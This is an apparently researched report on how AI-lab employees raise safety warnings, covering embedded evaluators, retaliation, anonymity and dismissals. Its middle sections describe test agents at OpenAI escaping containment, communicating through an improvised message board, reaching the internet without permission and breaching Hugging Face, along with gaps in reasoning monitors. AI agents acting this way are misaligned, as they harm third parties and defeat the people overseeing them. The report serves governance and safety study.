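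Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret confidentially to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer whose concern involves no violation can't count on that immunity. There is little evidence on how often confidential reports to authorities leak, so it is hard to say whether the remaining risk is serious.

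In practice, few officials could quickly judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was valid. Inspectors reached Theranos long after Cheung and Shultz had resigned, even though the technical problem there was simpler. Outside experts who already work inside an AI developer could respond much faster.

### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, leading AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations: METR, Apollo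 Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms vary considerably. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe some of the terms for METR at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describe the two pilots at OpenAI.

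| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
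| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it as a voluntary step. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

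One assessment from inside Anthropic is already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

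METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The redactions matter less to people inside Anthropic, who had to see the evidence to remove it.

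Money could also affect an assessor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic does, however, pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

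### Whether employees can take concerns to assessors

Both companies have described embedded assessors as people who test models and examine records. It is unclear whether employees may bring them concerns unprompted, and neither company appears to have formally designated them to receive such reports. An engineer who mentions a faulty test to an assessor over lunch is using an informal route.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee for telling an assessor about a safety concern. An assessor has an employee's access but is not a covered employee, has no authority over her, and doesn't work for the government. Her company could fill this gap by promising in its own policy that employees may speak freely to assessors.

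According to Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors and misunderstandings out of a public report. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim reveals that somebody made it, and if only a few people know the facts, the company may easily guess who. An assessor can protect the employee better by treating her remark as a hint about where to look, then finding the fault in the records.

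Assessors may have a better path to the board than employees do. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if it can't resolve a dispute with OpenAI over its working conditions. AIWI found no such direct path for a dissatisfied employee. If executives reject an engineer's concern but an assessor confirms it and includes it in the findings, the concern still reaches directors without depending on those executives.

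An outside assessor can help directly with a concern only if it falls within the assessor's subject. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, so an engineer's concern about weak protections against biological weapons would be outside its scope. Assessors could still help indirectly by serving as the independent reviewers a company needs to estimate its capture rate.

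Short visits are another limitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a problem. Transluce's first pilot will end around mid-January 2027. Transluce plans a broader assessment early that year but has not settled the details, so an engineer who finds a fault in February may have no Transluce assessor on site to tell.

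## From warning to decision inside AI developers

Outside assessors can pass on a warning, but only people inside the developer can quickly stop a running test. At OpenAI, several groups share that responsibility. On-call staff respond to alerts from monitoring tools. The Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can delay a release. A warning that an employee gives to one of these groups may never reach the others.

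### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board where agents communicated with one another, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told.

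On June 27, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident on July 5, after the agents overloaded the system that hosted the message board. Staff took the system offline, cut off the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although two groups of staff had already seen the board.

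The breach took place from July 11 to 13, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realize its own agents were responsible until a week later.

Months before the breach, two employees sent another warning by email to OpenAI's top executives, saying they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in September, and Business Standard also ran the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. The company responded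 that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a brief summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

The employees seem to have been right that there was a gap. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the breach. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But the emails may have been about other tests, and their exact dates are unclear.

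| Warning | Who is known to have received it | Stage at which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May | An internal team | Passing on |
| Alert on June 27 | On-call staff | Acting, and apparently passing on |
| Emails about monitoring | Top executives | Acting |

The May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident, and a better route to the executives might have helped with that. People with authority read and answered the emails but put the schedule first. A better route would not have helped there, because the emails had to reach readers who could overrule the executives, such as the board's committee.

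When several teams each see part of a problem, each part can look harmless. Suppose staff initially put the chance that a test is out of control at 5%, and an odd sighting is four times as likely if the test is out of control as if it isn't. One sighting raises the chance to about 17%, and two independent sightings raise it to about 46%. If people stop a test only when the chance exceeds 30%, two teams that know of one sighting each will both let it run, but one person who knew of both would stop it. The real sightings both involved the message board, so they were not fully independent, and the second would have raised the chance by less than in this example.

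Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other odd events its staff investigated that spring without finding a problem. OpenAI's own assessments differ slightly. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's technical report as stating that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but OpenAI wrote "should have" in the blog post it published the same day.

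It is unclear whether anyone used OpenAI's formal channel. The company's reporting policy has covered weak safeguards against known risks since January 2026, so the team that saw the message board in May could have gone to Compliance. If the two employees had done so, Compliance might have taken their concern to the board's committee, or it might have concluded that the right executives had already decided. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee heard any of these warnings before the breach, or whether the on-call staff in June knew about the May sighting.

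The outside investigation of the breach doesn't answer these questions. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Almost everything known about the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke anonymously. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to problems before the breach.

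### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

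In June, the staff confirmed that the activity was real and let the test continue. Under the new rule, that confirmation would be a reason to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

Pausing by default means accepting false alarms. If one severe alert in 50 is real and each pause lasts six hours, the company loses 300 hours (12.5 days) of testing for each real emergency it stops. That may still be a small loss, because each pause would hold up one test, whereas OpenAI's largest planned training run of the kind involved was still on hold on August 26, five weeks after the company disclosed the breach.

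The 30-minute rule applies to alerts from monitors. It is less clear what happens when an employee notices a problem. OpenAI plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. Clear definitions would probably help, as they seem to with falls in hospitals. But the May team saw a kind of behavior that might not have been on any list, so the company also needs a rule for events that fit no category.

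Many safety procedures also apply mainly when a company is about to release a model. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a similar gap in Europe, where companies must report serious incidents only once a model is on the market. An employee worried about an internal test may therefore have no release decision to object to.

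### Warnings that reached the board

OpenAI's board had received warnings about the company's leadership before it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had written memos about Altman. One began by listing what Sutskever called a consistent pattern, with "Lying" as the first item, according to Tech Brew, which drew on reporting by The New Yorker. Sutskever led the board's push to fire Altman for not being "consistently candid", according to Fortune (2024). A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

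OpenAI's directors learned of at least one lapse in safety procedure. In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. A joint OpenAI-Microsoft "deployment safety board" was supposed to review new models before release. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out that the tests had gone ahead without this review only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the deployment safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to NZ Herald.

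In that case, an informal route worked after management had failed to tell the directors. But it depended on an employee happening to be in the same hallway as a director, recognizing them and daring to speak. The case is therefore also a good argument for giving employees a regular way to reach the board.

The board's removal of Altman as chief executive lasted less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned. The directors had explained very little publicly, so employees who might have shared the directors' worries had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. A board may be unable to use its legal power to remove an executive if the staff and investors side with him.

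Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had also raised security concerns with top leaders and directors, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

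OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. The timing suggests that the breach prompted this move more than years of warnings did, though the warnings may have helped the company decide what to fix.

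In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised. The case only partly supports their earlier warnings, because stricter limits on access to code would not stop an employee from hiding a device in a conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel, which is closer to what they had warned about.

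### Deadlines and rejected warnings

A deadline gives an executive a strong reason to reject a warning, because the delay would be certain and immediate, while the harm may never happen. In 2024, OpenAI compressed its safety testing of the model GPT-4o into a single week before launch. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* takes its title from an insider's assessment of that testing. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

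Executives can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If acting on a rejected warning would have prevented serious harm in 5% of cases, an executive who rejects ten warnings has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no serious harm. She may reasonably feel that her judgment has been good, and the employees who raised the warnings may seem to worry too much.

An employee who raises a concern may not be able to tell whether executives rejected it or never received it, because the work continues in both cases. One way to find out is to ask the decision-maker to restate the concern in words the employee accepts. If the decision-maker can't, the concern has not surfaced, and someone needs to explain it again. If the decision-maker can, repeating it will probably achieve little, and the employee needs a review by someone who did not make the original decision.

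### Petitions, resignations and the press

Employees who think their leaders can't or won't act alone may turn to people outside the company. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, and Willison reported 1,324.

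A petition makes each signer less conspicuous, and this one was unusually safe to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI put out its own statement that the world will need to pace frontier development at some point. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how willing employees are to contradict their bosses. The petition also warned of a general danger, and such a warning can't replace a report that a particular test is faulty.

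The signers addressed Washington because, in the words of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two companies might each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each company gains more by racing, whether the other slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), but if both race, each gains 1 instead of 3. An employee who persuades her chief executive of the danger does not change what the other company will do.

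However, companies do sometimes hold back a model on their own. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is unclear whether employees' warnings contributed to the decision. But the decision is a reason to doubt any executive who says competition makes it impossible to delay a single release.

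David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an October essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of its failures were growing as AI became more capable. He cited its failure to keep its models under control during testing. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A hotline investigator could do little with such a complaint, because Robinson criticized the company's whole approach and did not accuse his colleagues of wrongdoing.

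Giving up a job makes a warning more credible, because few people would do it over a worry they didn't have. But the company also loses someone who might have noticed the next problem.

Other employees stayed and talked to reporters. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

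OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are at companies with roughly 10,000 employees between them, and some of the sources may have been outsiders. The report does indicate that people inside the companies were debating the danger, so at least some were speaking up. The complaint that executives are out of touch is harder to judge. Altman and Amodei have both publicly discussed slowing AI development, which suggests they have heard the general concern. They may understand it but give more weight to the downsides of delay, or they may know less than their researchers about what particular models have done in tests. A better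 internal channel would help much more if they lack that knowledge.

### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a standing team that would check a developer's risk management and report directly to the board. Large companies often divide risk management into three "lines". The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, which includes safety and compliance staff, supports and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, is independent of senior management and tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs.

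Auditors can find a gap even if no employee dares to report it. An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have listed every test of a powerful model and checked which ones the monitors covered. The list would have shown that the monitors were not running on some of the hacking tests, and the board could have asked why. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee whose concern had been rejected by executives could then reach the directors without going through them.

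Research in other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that auditors create extra work, that senior management can capture them, and that they are only useful if they can recognize bad practices. At an AI developer, auditors would need enough technical knowledge to tell when a test is uninformative. A three-month audit would also finish too late to settle a dispute over next week's release. A 30-person laboratory could hardly afford a separate audit team, though it could pay an outsider to do a similar check once or twice a year.

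### Written answers

Requiring executives to answer warnings in writing, with reasons, is cheaper and works at a company of any size. A record of who received the warning and what they decided would prevent the kind of uncertainty that followed the May sighting. Executives may also think more carefully about decisions they have to sign.

A useful rule would have to require more than an answer and a reason. The two employees in the OpenAI emails got both, and the reason was that the models had to come out on time. The rule could require the executive to state the concern, explain why the risk was acceptable or what the company would do about it, and name the evidence that would change the decision. Sending a copy outside the chain of command, such as to the board's committee, would let a second person notice if the schedule was the only reason. NASA's dissent procedure comes close to this.

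Lawyers may dislike written answers to warnings. After the breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. An executive who expects investigators to read her answer might keep it bland or respond by phone instead. But a careful written answer can also protect her later by showing that she took the warning seriously and had good reasons for her decision.

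### Authority to pause

When a test goes wrong overnight, someone nearby needs the authority to pause it, because an audit or a written answer won't stop it. The published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored left this authority unclear, and an on-call engineer who has to work out who can pause a test during an emergency will lose time.

The authority to stop work is not enough if people are afraid to use it or don't recognize the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that authority in 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 people, even though a key pressure test had given strange results. An engineer who pauses an important test over a false alarm delays her colleagues, and they all know she did it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reduces the social pressure not to pause because the engineer is following an instruction. A company could also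 reduce that pressure when employees notice a problem themselves, by letting anyone working on a test pause it for a few hours without having to prove it is dangerous.

Fewer people should have the authority to restart than to pause, because a mistaken restart can bring the danger back, while a mistaken pause only delays work by a few hours. In July, OpenAI's staff stopped the agents' activity, but testing resumed two days later, before the leaders understood what the agents had been doing. If the person approving the restart had been required to ask every team working with those models what it had seen, the May sighting might have come out before the breach.

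## Retaliation, confidentiality and anonymity in small teams

An engineer who reports a concern, pauses a test or challenges a release may later face retaliation, such as dismissal, a poor review or exclusion from good projects. Fear of retaliation is one reason people stay silent. Estimates of how often retaliation happens range from about 4% to 79%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count.

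### How often retaliation happens

In its business ethics surveys, ECI asks employees who reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. Just under half said they had in the 2023 worldwide edition, which is probably the best recent figure. ECI's US figure was 21% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise probably comes from changes in the survey, in who answered it, or in what employees regard as retaliation.

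Other sources cover different people:

| Source | People or cases it counts | Share with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, worldwide, 2023 | Employees who reported misconduct | Just under half |
| US Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal employees who believed others knew they had made a report | About a third, including threats |
| Beri and Baker, 2026 | 30 notable whistleblowers | More than half |
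| Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, year to March 2024 | Cases that NHS staff brought to a guardian | About 4% |

The guardians' figure is low partly because many people visit a guardian before telling anyone else, so nobody has had a chance to punish them yet. Beri and Baker's figure is high partly because whistleblowers who suffer badly are more likely to become well known.

The measured rate of retaliation can depend heavily on how a survey defines it. Suppose 100 people report misconduct. Ten lose their jobs or their rank, and another 30 keep both but find that colleagues avoid them. A survey that counts only formal penalties would give a retaliation rate of 10%, while one that also counts avoidance by colleagues would give 40%.

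Employees can also misjudge whether they faced retaliation. One who loses a project soon after making a report may blame the report when the project was ending anyway, while another may believe a manager's false claim of budget cuts. Researchers could estimate retaliation more accurately by comparing people who reported with similar colleagues who did not. If 25% of the reporters and 10% of the others lose a project within a year, reporting may account for about 15 percentage points. The comparison could still mislead, because people who report may already have been on bad terms with their managers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI developers, or even a simple survey figure on retaliation.

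### Lost projects and other quiet penalties

Much retaliation never appears in a personnel file. In a 2011 US survey by the Ethics Resource Center (now ECI), nearly two thirds of people who had suffered retaliation said managers had shut them out of decisions and work, while about a third said they had been demoted.

A researcher at an AI developer needs computing time, access to unreleased models and colleagues who want to work with her. A manager can limit any of these with a decision that looks routine. If her experiment waits three weeks for computing time, she may never learn whether the queue was long or somebody moved her down it.

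A company can look for such penalties if it knows who made the report. In ECI's 2017 US survey, about seven in ten people who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their report, so the first check should be early. Later checks would catch a poor annual review. A 100-person laboratory might have only two or three reporters a year, which is too few for statistics. But for each reporter, someone outside their management chain could compare their projects, pay and computer time before and after the report.

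Nobody can run that check for an anonymous reporter. She may also have trouble in court, because her employer can argue that it couldn't have punished her for a report it didn't know she had made.

### Anonymity when few people know

Suppose six people know that a test for dangerous abilities ran with a faulty setting, and one of them reports it anonymously. With no other information, their manager would give each a one-in-six chance of being the reporter. But if one engineer has already objected openly, the manager may think she is five times as likely to be the reporter as each of the others. Her chance is then one half, because she is as likely to be the reporter as the other five combined.

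More generally, if *n* people know the fact and one of them is *w* times as likely as each of the others to have reported it, that person's chance is

w / (w + n − 1)

| People who know the fact | Nobody stands out | One person is 5 times as likely | One person is 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% |

A manager may work out which engineer wrote an anonymous report if that engineer has already objected openly. The manager may also recognize a phrase the engineer often uses, or check who recently opened the file that the report describes.

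Staff who discuss a concern informally first, as OpenAI asks its employees to do, therefore give up much of their anonymity before they file a report. Talking first may still be good advice, since most concerns probably go no further than that conversation. But employees should know that it makes a later report easier to trace to them, particularly in a small team.

People who object openly but never report anything are also at risk. In the example, there is a 50% chance that one of the other five wrote the report, so a manager who punished the most likely suspect would punish the wrong person half the time. An engineer who expects this may decide not to object even in conversation. A ban on retaliation should therefore cover suspected reporters too, as section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does for the reports it protects.

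General warnings reveal much less about who wrote them than specific reports do. None of the four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter gave a name, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8*. The letter described no particular test or meeting, so any of several hundred colleagues could have signed it. A report that a company can act on quickly needs more detail, and that detail reduces the number of people who could have written it.

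### Outside intake, delay and joint reports

An outside firm that receives reports can hide the reporter's voice, email address and writing style, but it can't change how many people knew what was reported. If only six people know about a faulty test, whoever reports it is far easier to identify than one of the thousands of pilots who report to NASA.

An outside recipient can do more by hiding the existence of the report. Suppose auditors inspect a random 10% of a company's tests each month, plus any test that someone has reported. The manager thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has reported his. When the auditors arrive, the chance that a report brought them is

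0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

The chance that the outspoken engineer is the reporter is half of that, or about 8%. If auditors came only after reports, their arrival would show that someone had reported, and the chance that it was her would be 50%. The random inspections would also help the company estimate its capture rate, but they wouldn't help with a disagreement over a release.

Waiting can help protect the reporter if more people learn the fact in the meantime. If 30 people know about the faulty setting a month later, the chance that the outspoken engineer reported it falls from 50% to 5/34, or about 15%. A report about last year's falsified expenses can wait that long, but a month is too long when the report concerns a model due for release in three weeks. In that case, the recipient could fix the test at once and delay asking who had known about the faulty setting.

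Joint reports weaken anonymity. If the manager knows that three of a team's six members wrote a report together, each member has on average a 50% chance of being one of them. But three matching accounts are harder to dismiss as a personal grudge, and punishing half a team is disruptive and conspicuous. The main difficulty is organizing the report, because one person has to ask the others to join and any of them could tell the manager.

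In a 2012 law review article about "information escrows", Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a neutral party keep each report sealed until a second person submits a matching one, so nobody has to recruit allies. If an engineer submits a report and each of five colleagues has a 20% chance of submitting a matching one, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. About a third of such reports would stay sealed, which would be dangerous if they described a hazard, so the escrow would need to open automatically some days before a release.

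None of these remedies provides strong anonymity in a team of six. An employee there may do better to give her name and rely on the recipient to watch for retaliation, provided the recipient doesn't work under the person she is accusing.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit terms

Employees can lose money for speaking out even after they leave. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to accept broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would essentially have barred them indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

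Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. In a statement that thezvi reprinted, he said OpenAI's paperwork and messages made clear he would lose his equity in 60 days. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity.

OpenAI apologized within days. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Later in May, OpenAI said it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the clauses, which is weaker than revoking them.

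Other AI developers besides OpenAI have used nondisparagement clauses. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had contained them, and said it would not enforce them against former staff who wanted to raise safety concerns. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing such a clause.

Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could write similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would stop employers from using contracts to take away the rights it creates.

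### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The Information reported that OpenAI had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

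Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview, which thezvi summarized in June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and technical secrets better against spies, particularly from China, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He also said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned.

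The alleged leak involved a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months before. He said he had first removed the confidential information. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he said was no secret. OpenAI also told him he had been unforthcoming, because he couldn't remember whom he gave the document to. He said its investigators had asked about the team's loyalty to the company and about his conduct during the board's attempt to remove Altman. He had not signed the employees' letter demanding that the directors resign. OpenAI offered to let him keep equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

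OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

These accounts conflict on why Aschenbrenner was dismissed, and no independent finding appears to be public. If someone at OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, then the memo contributed to the decision, even if OpenAI also sincerely objected to the shared document. Reuters later reported that other employees had raised similar security concerns, which makes his worry more credible but is not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed him.

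The memo reached directors, so the concern surfaced. An anonymous version might not have protected him, because anyone who had read the original could have recognized it. The alleged warning from human resources would matter even without the dismissal, because an employee who believes that writing to the board is an offense loses the most obvious way to bypass the executives.

### The October 2026 dismissals

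On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

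A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct and made recommendations to the company. They gave further details on social media, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

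| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact for the investigation and tried to follow policies that were still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property |
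| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been using the inbox for recruiting with permission, had asked for the access to end, and reported the accidental opening within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally and never specified what he had said to METR or when. Balesni's outside work concerned an agreement among companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehavior. Balesni said he had discussed this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

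The three also denied rumors that they were the source of a September article in The Information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. They had heard another rumor that someone had improperly shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer.

OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside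 evaluator. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

OpenAI may therefore have evidence that the three researchers' answers do not address. Its evidence may equally concern behavior that many colleagues shared and managers had tolerated. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing which documents or messages were involved, which rule covered them at the time, and how OpenAI treated other people who did the same. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

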